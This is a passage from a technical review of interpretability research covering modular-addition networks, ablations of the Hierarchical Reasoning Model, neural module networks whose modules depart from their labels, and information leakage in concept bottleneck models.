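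This doesn't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that a neuron treats as similar but not identical. Take frequency 17, one of the main frequencies in the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues. Moving one place round that circle changes the number by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 59. The neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17, and their neighbours are 55 and 24. In general, if d is this step, an approximate coset around c is

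c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d

A neuron with this frequency responds most strongly near the middle of such a set and more weakly towards its ends. The run 3, 10, 17, 24 looks like a coset modulo 7, but after 52 it continues with 0 instead of returning to 3.

The proposed algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, uses several frequencies. For each frequency, neurons select an approximate coset that contains the answer. The output layer then adds up the evidence from all the frequencies. The correct answer is near the middle of the coset every time, while a wrong answer may be close to the correct one at one frequency but is unlikely to be close at all of them.

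How many circles does a network need? McCracken and colleagues assume that the frequencies are random and that each contributes a cosine of height 1 to the logits. With m frequencies, the correct answer then scores m. They estimate that its lead over every other answer exceeds δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ρ is a probability, not a representation. For n = 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the right-hand side is

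(2 × 4.078 + 2 × 1.609) / (3.447 − 1) = 11.37/2.447 ≈ 4.65

so the formula calls for at least 5 frequencies. The correct answer then scores 5, and with 90 per cent probability every other answer scores below 4.5. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about two frequencies, since the number grows with the logarithm of n.

The proof relies on rough approximations, one of which McCracken and colleagues describe as "quite bad" in some cases. It also gives a number of frequencies that is enough, but a network may need fewer. For n = 59, a direct count shows that four random frequencies already meet the same target. For n = 113, the formula gives six, but the main network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five. The probability and margin are also free choices, so the real prediction is how the number of frequencies grows with n.

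### From a torus to a circle

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, give a geometric version of the argument. If a network places a on one circle and b on another, the pairs (a, b) form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Let u and v be the two angles. Addition then corresponds to the map

(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) → (cos(u + v), sin(u + v))

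from the torus to a circle. The researchers propose that all the networks they study approximate this map and differ only in the shapes that come in between.

The researchers assume that each neuron's input after attention is a wave in a plus a wave of the same frequency in b. If the two waves in each neuron have the same shift, these inputs form the disc of midpoints that the Pizza uses. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form the torus. Adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles produces the disc, so the researchers count the disc as a version of the torus with fewer dimensions.

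Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Model B, the standard example of a Clock, and examined the neurons that use frequency 21. An ideal Clock has already added the angles by this stage, so the inputs to its neurons would lie on a circle. In Model B the inputs formed a disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The researchers conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally.

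That conclusion is too strong if it means attention never multiplies. According to an appendix, some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond to a wave in a + b, and attention acts as a weak nonlinear step. Similarly, in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, two of the four heads contributed to the multiplication. The evidence does support the weaker claim that much of the multiplication happens in the feed-forward part.

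The researchers also trained 703 networks of each kind and compared them by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. When they compared which pair (a, b) made each neuron respond most, networks with constant attention were only 0.03 from those with ordinary attention, while both were at least 0.17 from networks that concatenate the embeddings. For gradient symmetry, the distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.78, which is labelled a very strong difference in the paper's table. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the two are very close on every measure. The two kinds of network have similar neurons in the first feed-forward layer, but their logits respond differently to small changes in the embeddings.

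### How much the common description rules out

Part of the agreement follows from the definitions. An approximate coset can extend any number of steps in either direction, even around the whole circle. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Any network whose neurons have sinusoidal responses therefore fits the description, whether it is a Clock, a Pizza or an undiscovered type.

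The description "a map from a torus to a circle" is similarly broad. It fits any network that starts with two circles and produces logits that vary as a wave in a + b, including an ideal Clock. Only measurements inside trained networks count as evidence against the Clock.

To test whether neurons really respond in waves, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves. In networks without attention, up to four layers deep, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, waves in a and b separately were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. If a network had memorised its answers and had no periodic structure, its accuracy would have fallen when its neurons were replaced.

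The logarithmic growth was a new prediction, and it held for moduli into the thousands. An important exception is networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every available frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Their formula can't explain the reduction because it shows only that a few frequencies are enough, and the largest possible margin still requires all of them.

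A composite modulus allows another test. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron with that frequency can't distinguish 1 from 7 or 13, and these numbers belong to the same exact coset. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem wherever they could, but networks often learned just one frequency with exact cosets, along with others that gave only approximate cosets. Over 5,000 training runs modulo 66, frequencies with exact cosets were still more common than others. Neither the Clock nor the Pizza formula explains this preference, so the description by cosets adds something they lack.

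By contrast, He and colleagues prove that, in their setting, random initialization spreads the neurons evenly over the available representations whenever the order of combination doesn't matter, as in addition modulo 66. The results don't contradict each other, because their networks square their inputs and train on every pair. Training both kinds of network on the same modulus would show whether the preference comes from the task or the architecture.

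McCracken and colleagues conjecture that cosets and approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they note that groups between their two extremes, modular addition and permutations, are untested. In an appendix, they place their shared solution at Marr's computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves. Sharing a solution at that level is a weaker similarity than sharing an algorithm, and it doesn't determine what any particular layer does. The abstract algorithm is the same whether attention multiplies coordinates or a feed-forward layer doubles an angle.

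Describing a network only as a map from a torus to a circle leaves out details that can affect its answers. On the twelve-hour clock, for example, a torus can separate pairs of opposite numbers such as 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, but a disc can't. The description therefore isn't enough to predict which sums the network will get wrong when it has a single circle to work with.

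## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its planner and worker modules

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules, a slow one intended for planning and a fast one intended for working out details. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* as a brain-inspired network for puzzles that take many steps to solve. It has 27 million weights, compared with billions in large language models, and it learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples.

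The puzzles were very hard Sudokus, mazes of 30 by 30 cells in which the solver had to find the shortest path, and tasks from the ARC-AGI benchmark. An ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. HRM solved 55.0 per cent of the Sudokus, 74.5 per cent of the mazes and 40.3 per cent of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark's first version. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested on the Sudokus and mazes solved none of them.

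### Two modules inside a loop

HRM keeps a slow state z_H and a fast state z_L, which are both lists of numbers for each cell of the grid. With x for the embedded puzzle, the two modules update them by

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Both modules are four-layer transformers with the same architecture but separate weights. In the published experiments, the fast module takes two steps, then the slow module takes one, and this cycle runs twice. These six updates make up a segment, after which an output layer computes the answer from z_H.

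An outer loop then starts another segment from the final states of the last one, for up to 16 segments in total. Training computes a loss on the answer after each segment and then updates the weights, a method called deep supervision. A small halting layer uses z_H to estimate whether stopping or continuing is better. If stopping is estimated to be better, training moves on to a new puzzle. Over 16 segments, the data passes through the equivalent of 384 transformer layers, although the network contains only eight.

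The architecture determines part of what each module does. Only the fast module receives the puzzle directly, and z_H has to contain the final answer because it is the output layer's only input. But nothing forces z_H to hold a plan. The loss compares the answer with the correct grid, and there is no correct plan to compare z_H with.

### The case for a hierarchy

Wang and colleagues based the hierarchy on the brain, where higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods and guide faster activity in lower areas. They also had an engineering reason. When a network applies the same layers repeatedly, each step tends to change its state less than the one before, so further steps achieve little. In HRM, the fast module is meant to settle in this way within each cycle, and the slow module's update is then meant to give it a new context so that its state starts changing again.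 Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence, and their plots show the fast state's updates shrinking within each cycle and jumping after each slow update.

They also found a difference between the trained states. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where each λ_i is the variance along one of the main directions. Two directions with equal variance give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.22. Over 100 Sudokus, the ratio was 89.95 for the slow state and 30.22 for the fast one. In an untrained copy the two were almost equal, at 40.75 and 42.09, so training produced the difference. Wang and colleagues compare this with the mouse cortex, where higher areas also use more dimensions, but they stress that the evidence is correlational. A state that has to spell out a different finished grid for every puzzle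 would also need many dimensions, whether or not it contained a plan.

The paper mainly compares HRM with an eight-layer transformer of the same size, which solved none of the Sudokus and 21 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. But according to the paper, HRM adds both the hierarchy and adaptive halting to this transformer, so the comparison can't show which of them improved the results.

### The same size without the hierarchy

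ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran a more informative test in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives HRM's scores on hidden tasks as 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Frontier systems have since scored far higher. The researchers also replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept the rest of the training procedure, including the outer loop. On the public tasks, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM.

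An equal-size baseline tests whether a module's claimed function explains the network's performance. If a network without a planner scores almost as well under the same training, the planner can't account for most of the score. Matching the size matters because a larger network might do better regardless of what its modules do.

The hierarchy helped somewhat. HRM and the transformer performed equally well with a single segment. HRM did better with more segments, though its lead shrank again as the number grew further. Some of that lead may not have come from the hierarchy, because ARC Prize did not tune the transformer and HRM used more computation. HRM passes its data through 24 layers per segment, compared with eight for an eight-layer transformer.

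The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one segment to two, which adds a single refinement, raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. A network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one beat a network trained with one by more than 15 points, while extra segments at test time added less. The loop therefore helped mainly through training, although its description suggests that it helps by letting the network improve its answer to the current puzzle.

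Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module as well. They gave the fast module eight layers and ran it for one step per segment. This version performed as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21. The released code uses the halting signal to set how long to train on each puzzle, but they noticed that it ignores the signal during evaluation and runs the maximum number of segments. When they used the signal to stop evaluation, accuracy was no better than on the full run.

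The division into two modules wasn't essential for Sudoku either, although repetition was. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared HRM with transformers trained on the same data under broadly matched settings. A recurrent transformer with only one state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, while a transformer that made a single pass got more than 30 cells wrong per puzzle.

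ARC Prize also tested how much HRM's score depends on training with tasks outside the evaluation set. HRM receives one input grid and a task identifier, never a task's example pairs together, so it must learn during training what rule the identifier stands for. Its training data therefore has to include the evaluation tasks' example pairs, though not the answers to their test grids. The data normally also includes 560 other tasks. When ARC Prize left those out, the score fell from 41 to 31 per cent. Most of the performance therefore came from fitting the particular tasks in the test, and much of the information HRM needs about a task is already in its weights before the slow module begins to work.

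Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that in earlier versions, showing the network a task's examples as context had worked well on larger datasets, but that identifiers did much better on the small amount of data in ARC-AGI. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

### One network for both jobs

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) rebuilt the Hierarchical Reasoning Model around a single two-layer network. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps two states but updates both with the same weights. *Less is More* interprets these states without a hierarchy, with z_H as the current answer and z_L as scratch work towards the next one. Only the z_L update includes the puzzle x in its input, and this difference lets the network perform the right update for each state.

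With seven million weights, TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3 and 5.0. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature of the model at a time on Sudoku, where the best version has five million weights and no attention.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| One network, two states | 87.4% |
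| Two separate networks, two states | 82.4% |
| One network, one state | 71.9% |
| One network, seven states | 77.6% |
| Gradient from the last updates only, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Using separate networks for the two jobs made the result worse, even though it doubled the number of weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit the small training set. But separate states helped, which fits the idea that the network needs to store its intermediate work separately from its answer. A single state was still enough to beat HRM's 55.0 per cent, so the benefit of separate states doesn't conflict with Rodrigues and Kang's recurrent transformer.

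These figures describe variants of TRM, which differs from HRM in several ways at once. Replacing attention with a simpler layer accounts for much of the improvement on Sudoku, since TRM with attention solved 74.7 per cent. Using the shortened gradient lowers TRM's accuracy especially sharply, almost to HRM's score. With more inner steps, HRM's own accuracy on Sudoku rose from 55.0 to 61.6 per cent at three cycles of three fast steps, then fell to 59.5 per cent at four cycles of four. But on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize found that any change from two steps at each level lowered the score.

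### What the two states hold

An equal-size baseline can't show that a module does nothing in the networks that have it. A network trained with a slow module may come to depend on it, even though another network can learn to solve the task without one. HRM does depend on its slow module. In the trained Sudoku network, Rodrigues and Kang set z_H to zero at one segment at a time. Doing this at the first segment lowered per-cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and doing it at the last lowered it by 26.0. Setting z_L to zero at a single segment lowered accuracy much less.

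To find out what the slow state contains, they copied it from the network's run on one Sudoku into its run on another. The answer to the second puzzle shifted towards that of the first, and even overwrote some of the second puzzle's given digits. When they held z_H fixed early in the run, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but holding z_L fixed had almost no effect. On Sudoku, the slow state therefore holds the developing solution, much as in Jolicoeur-Martineau's interpretation, rather than the strategy for finding it that one would expect of a planner.

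The same architecture divided the work differently when trained on mazes. From the fifth segment on, copying z_L from another maze destroyed 43 to 56 per cent of valid paths. Copying z_H had little effect until the last segment, when the output layer reads it. The unfinished route, the nearest thing to a plan in this task, was in z_L, the state of the supposed worker. But z_H still mattered, since setting it to zero throughout reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for z_L.

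Linear probes would have missed this. On Sudoku, probes detected whether a cell broke the row rule with 88.3 per cent accuracy from z_H and 88.2 per cent from z_L. Removing the directions the probes used did no more harm than removing random ones. On mazes, too, probes could read properties of the whole path from either state, although patching showed a clear difference between the two states.

### Why the training method needs a fixed point

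The ablations and baselines help identify the source of HRM's performance, but they don't test whether its loop computes what the designers' theory assumed. The outer loop contributes a great deal to the score, but it works in a way that nobody intended.

Backpropagation through time, the usual way to train a network that repeats the same module, traces the effect of each weight back through every repetition and requires storing all the intermediate states. HRM instead uses a one-step gradient, which goes back through only the last slow update and the last fast update and treats everything before them as constant.

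The justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, where another update would leave it unchanged. If F stands for the update and θ for the weights, a fixed point z* satisfies

z* = F(z*, x; θ)

A small change in θ alters the output of F directly. It also alters the state that F receives next time, which alters the output again, and so on. Adding up these effects gives

dz*/dθ = (I + J + J² + …) ∂F/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

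where J describes how the output of F responds to a change in the state. HRM keeps only the first term, I. The sum has this simple form because J is the same at every step once the state has stopped moving. If the state is still moving, each step has its own J, and the formula no longer gives the true gradient.

Even at a fixed point, the approximation is good only if J is small. For example, if z is a single number with the update F(z) = jz + θ, it settles at θ/(1 − j), which changes with θ at the rate 1/(1 − j). This rate is 1.11 for j = 0.1 and 10 for j = 0.9, but the one-step gradient gives 1 for any j.

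Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that HRM gets close to a fixed point. Each segment makes only four updates before the two that carry the gradient. Wang and colleagues offer a plot as evidence of convergence, but it comes from a much longer schedule than their experiments used, and even there the slow state is clearly changing at every step.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the fixed-point assumption by treating a whole segment as one update. If a correct solution is a fixed point of that update, a network that has found it should keep it through all later segments. HRM did so on the hard Sudokus in the test set, but on Sudokus with only one row or one cell left to fill in, it remained stable only about 75 per cent of the time. It often found the answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. Occasionally it failed in every segment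 on a puzzle with a single empty cell, which can happen because the architecture does not prevent HRM from changing the digits already given.

Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training. Every puzzle in the training set is hard, and the one-step gradient trains each segment separately to output the full solution. The network receives a nearly finished grid only when an earlier segment happens to produce one, which becomes common only late in training. To test this explanation, they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

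So HRM had learned to keep a solution only for puzzles like those in its training set. The theory assumed this behavior, but a model has to learn it in training. Still, the failure of the assumption doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much on the hard puzzles. In TRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried replacing the repeated updates with a procedure that solves for a fixed point, which would have better justified the one-step gradient, but training became slower and results on new puzzles got worse.

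### Sudden solutions and false fixed points

Averaged over the test puzzles, HRM's loss falls smoothly from segment to segment, as one would expect from a loop that refines its answer a little each time. Ren and Liu found that on single puzzles, the loss drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments and then, if the network succeeds, falls to zero almost at once.

The average error can fall smoothly even if the model solves each puzzle suddenly. Suppose ten puzzles each have ten wrong cells, and HRM completely solves a different one in each of ten segments. The average error then falls by one cell per segment, although no puzzle improves gradually. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its solution iteratively, but the error curves they show are also averages, so they don't rule out sudden solutions.

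During the level stretch, the state often stays near a false fixed point, a state that the updates keep returning to although its answer is wrong. In one example, Ren and Liu started the network from many different states between a false fixed point and the true one. It reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the true one, but when it started closer to the false one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently.

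Ren and Liu measured the error in an answer by counting conflicts. A row with two 5s and no other repeats adds one to the total. The false fixed point in their example had few conflicts, and along the straight line from it to the true fixed point, the count rose slightly before falling to zero. A process that only reduced conflicts would therefore also get stuck at the false point. Ren and Liu say it is too early to conclude that HRM works this way.

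They conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning, settling at whichever fixed point it meets first. If so, more guesses should improve accuracy. They ran HRM on nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, which doesn't change the difficulty, and took a majority vote among the runs in which the halting layer had signalled a stop. Accuracy rose from 55.0 per cent, with one run per puzzle, to 73.2 per cent. Voting among ten sets of weights saved during the same training run gave 64.2 per cent, and combining both kinds of voting gave 85.4 per cent. Adding the easier training puzzles as well raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent, though this result requires many runs per puzzle.

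Voting also improves networks that have no loop, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence that the model is guessing. The curves for individual puzzles are stronger evidence, because they show that most segments between the first improvement and the solution do not improve the answer.

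## Modules and concept layers that depart from their labels

The design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model doesn't specify what a plan looks like, so its form depends on training. Other designs give a part of the network a specific job that a person can check, such as finding the dogs in a picture or reporting whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. If the part does that job, its output helps explain how the network reached its answer. But after training, the part may do a different job, or it may do the intended job and also carry other information.

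### A sentence split into modules

A neural module network, a design that Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns a question into a small program and runs it with a separate module for each kind of step. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether trained modules carry out their own steps. One of their tasks, NLVR2, shows two photographs and a sentence, and the network has to decide whether the sentence is true. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the program is:

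| Module | What it should return |
|---|---|
| find[dog] | every dog |
| filter[brown] | the brown dogs among them |
| relocate[tongue] | the tongues of those dogs |
| filter[exposed] | the tongues that are sticking out |
| with-relation[with] | the brown dogs that have such a tongue |
| in-right-image | those in the right-hand picture |
| exist | true if there is at least one |

An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each picture, and the modules pass on a probability for every box. Suppose "find" gives a white dog 0.9. "Filter" multiplies this by its own score for "brown", say 0.05, which leaves 0.045. The result would be the same if "find" gave the white dog 0.05 and "filter" gave it 0.9. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, just as it was for the different ways of splitting a multiplication by six between two weights.

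Subramanian and colleagues found a module that departed from its label when a network judged the sentence "All the dogs are black". The network was supposed to count the dogs, count the black dogs and compare the two numbers. It correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had missed one of the dogs because it was doing part of the "filter" module's job.

### Scoring each module

To measure how closely modules follow their labels, experts drew the correct boxes for every module in 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues gave the networks the correct programs, so a bad program couldn't cause a bad score. They scored each module by F1, which combines the share of its chosen boxes that are correct with the share of the correct boxes that it chooses. A perfect module could reach only 0.89 on average, because the detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object.

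| Version of the network | Accuracy | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Count" sees the image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" has under 300 weights and no image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

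The most accurate version had the least faithful modules. Its "count" module received the boxes' image features as well as their probabilities, so it could do the work of the earlier modules. In one example, it correctly counted three objects although "find" had returned meaningless probabilities for most boxes. A "count" module that only adds up probabilities can't compensate for bad ones, so the earlier modules have to supply better ones.

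Isolating the words also prevents the "find" module from using information about other words. Because of attention, the activations for "car" in "red car" may also contain "red", so "find" can search for red cars by itself. In one picture, "find[llamas]" selected no llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. It selected the right boxes once the researchers removed the other words from its input.

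The pretraining supervised "find" and "filter" directly, using labelled boxes from a different dataset. Together with the isolated words, it raised the module score to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than the most flexible version's. A network without modules reached an accuracy of 71.7 per cent.

Even 0.47 is far below 0.89, but a low score doesn't always mean that a module has taken on another job. In the best version, "find" scored 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, which suggests that its low scores often came from failing at its intended job. The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers average the scores. Pooling all the boxes before calculating F1 gives a rise from 0.11 to 0.38, while averaging over individual uses of a module gives a rise from 0.39 to 0.55.

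Supervision did not reduce accuracy on DROP, a set of questions about written passages. The modules here select words instead of boxes, and Subramanian and colleagues measured how far their selections were from human annotations on 215 questions. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates lowered the average distance from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The ordinary "find" and "filter" modules also improved, although they had no labels of their own.

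Some versions of the model included a shortcut module that could read an answer from the passage without intermediate steps. Removing it improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

Faithful modules do not always work better in new combinations. On DROP, networks trained on questions about maximums were tested on questions about minimums, with similar splits for "greater than" and "less than". Module supervision raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. But on NLVR2, in three tests with longer or differently combined programs, the least faithful network tended to do best.

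*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) reviews a related test called CLOSURE, which rearranges familiar steps into new kinds of questions about simple 3D shapes. One module network failed even when given correct programs. Another, whose modules pass each other only short lists of numbers, answered nearly all the questions correctly except for one family. The short lists may be the reason, but Berlot-Attwell points out that the second network also shared weights between modules and gave each module the image features.

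### One score, two meanings

In a concept bottleneck model, one layer is trained to predict named concepts, and later layers can use only those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the network as f(g(x)), where g might predict concepts such as "bone spurs" from an X-ray and f predicts the severity of arthritis from them. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that prediction, and f will recalculate the severity. On the tasks in that paper, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

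There are three ways to train the concept part, g, and the final part, f. Joint training minimizes the error in the final label plus λ times the error in the concepts. Sequential training fits g to the concepts, freezes it and then trains f on g's predictions. Independent training uses the true concept values to train f, so f receives g's output only when the network is in use.

Suppose the only concept is "black wings", and the task is to distinguish two equally common species that both have them. The true value of the concept is the same for both species, so f can't use it to do better than guessing. But g can give one species a score of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100 per cent, while f can identify the species by checking whether the score is above 0.75. This is called leakage. It also makes corrections harmful. If an expert raises a score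 of 0.6 to the true value of 1, f switches from the correct species to the wrong one.

Joint training encourages this leakage. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give an average concept loss of (0.105 + 0.511)/2, or about 0.31. Without leakage, f can do no better than chance between the species, which gives a label loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If f can turn the difference between the scores into confident answers, leakage lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 0.69/0.31, or about 2.25. A larger λ doesn't prevent this, because g can output scores of 0.99 and 0.95 instead, which lower the total loss for λ up to about 22.6.

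### Leakage in trained networks

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) looked for this in networks that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The dataset has ten concepts, and the researchers trained networks with only one of them in the bottleneck. The last column of the table shows the error when the final part of the network receives the true concept values.

| Concepts in the bottleneck | Joint training | Independent training | True values |
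|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Concept 10 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a bottleneck that contained only concept 10 did almost as well as one with all ten concepts. The true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly, so most of that performance must have come from other information encoded in the same number. With independent training, the error was about what one would expect from the concept alone.

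Margeloiu and colleagues also studied bird photographs, using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. Under both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers warn that saliency methods may be unsuited to showing which pixels a concept prediction depends on. Another possible explanation is that all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a network can predict the wing pattern by recognising the species.

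Leakage can also occur when training does not reward it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to answer two questions about handwritten digits, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", on images that contained neither. They froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones from its two scores alone. The true answer to both questions was always no, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. The score for "is it a 4?" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also contains information about which other digit the image shows.

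They then replaced the two questions with meaningless ones, each of which divided the images along a random plane. With 100 such concepts, the scores predicted odd or even with 92.4 per cent accuracy, while the true yes-or-no labels did so with 78.3 per cent accuracy. Even perfect labels can therefore contain a lot of information about a task when there are enough of them, including when the concepts are meaningless.

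A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the network had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but its bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, the answer is certain. Otherwise both answers are equally likely, so the true concepts allow 75 per cent accuracy overall. The jointly trained network exceeded 90 per cent, and both concept scores carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled node didn't solve the problem, because the node didn't reliably learn the missing concept.

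### Measuring and removing the extra information

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, since scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are both correct. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead estimate

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the final label, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted scores. H measures the uncertainty that remains about y, so the formula gives the information that the scores add to the true concepts. In the example with two species it is one bit, the most possible. To estimate it, the researchers train one classifier on c and another on c and ĉ together, and compare their losses. The estimates mostly followed the amount of leakage that they had built into artificial data, but some were negative, which a real amount of information can't be.

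Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score each concept separately:

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y))/H(y))

This is 1 in the two-species example and 0 if a score contains no more information about the label than the true concept does. Two networks in one comparison had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the final task. After the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one network did as well as a final part trained on true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The network with more leakage had the higher CTL. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The researchers also found that increasing λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, as the calculation for the two species suggests.

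In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the concept loss makes a node contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They add a penalty that pulls the node towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. They also add random noise, which makes small differences between scores harder to use. The table shows the share of the uncertainty about unlabelled, task-relevant features that the nodes removed, with task accuracy in brackets.

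| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% (99.9%) | 10.7% (92.7%) | 0.0% (24.9%) |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% (77.6%) | 3.4% (78.3%) | 2.4% (73.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% (73.8%) | 18.0% (72.4%) | 17.6% (70.5%) |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed the extra information and most of the accuracy, although the network still predicted every concept correctly. So nearly all of the ordinary network's success on this task had depended on leakage. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little. Almudévar and colleagues say the loss of accuracy should not count against the method, because it shows that the predictions rely less on unlabelled information. Weak and medium penalties gave the best results when the researchers corrected some of the concepts.

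A simpler approach is to round each score to 0 or 1, which makes 0.6 and 0.9 identical. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Accuracy was still high with raw scores but fell to about 50 per cent with rounded ones, as it should. Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty, so the paper recommends repeating the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the rounded results.

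### Leaving room for what the concepts miss

A list of concepts rarely contains everything that a task requires. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that networks should have access to the missing information, provided that correcting a concept still has the right effect. The proposed method adds a loss term that measures the error in the final label after every concept node is set to its true value. In the two-species example, this term would penalise f for changing its answer when the score rises from 0.6 to 1.

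Espinosa Zarlenga tested it on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A network with 500 unlabelled nodes beside its 22 concept nodes had an accuracy of 73.3 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck without the unlabelled nodes. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved both. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five nodes with the largest weights in the final layer for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both networks, about as many as in two independently trained bottlenecks with different seeds. Without the extra loss term, only 2.0 were the same.

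This is good evidence that the concept nodes kept their functions, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the network's decisions. The concept scores were no better than in the other network, so the extra 26 percentage points must have come mostly from the unlabelled nodes. Many small weights can together have a large effect even if none is among the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain its answers either when concepts are missing.

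*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts well-controlled leakage of extra information about the task, but considers leakage always undesirable when one concept's node carries information about another concept.

### What keeps a part to its job

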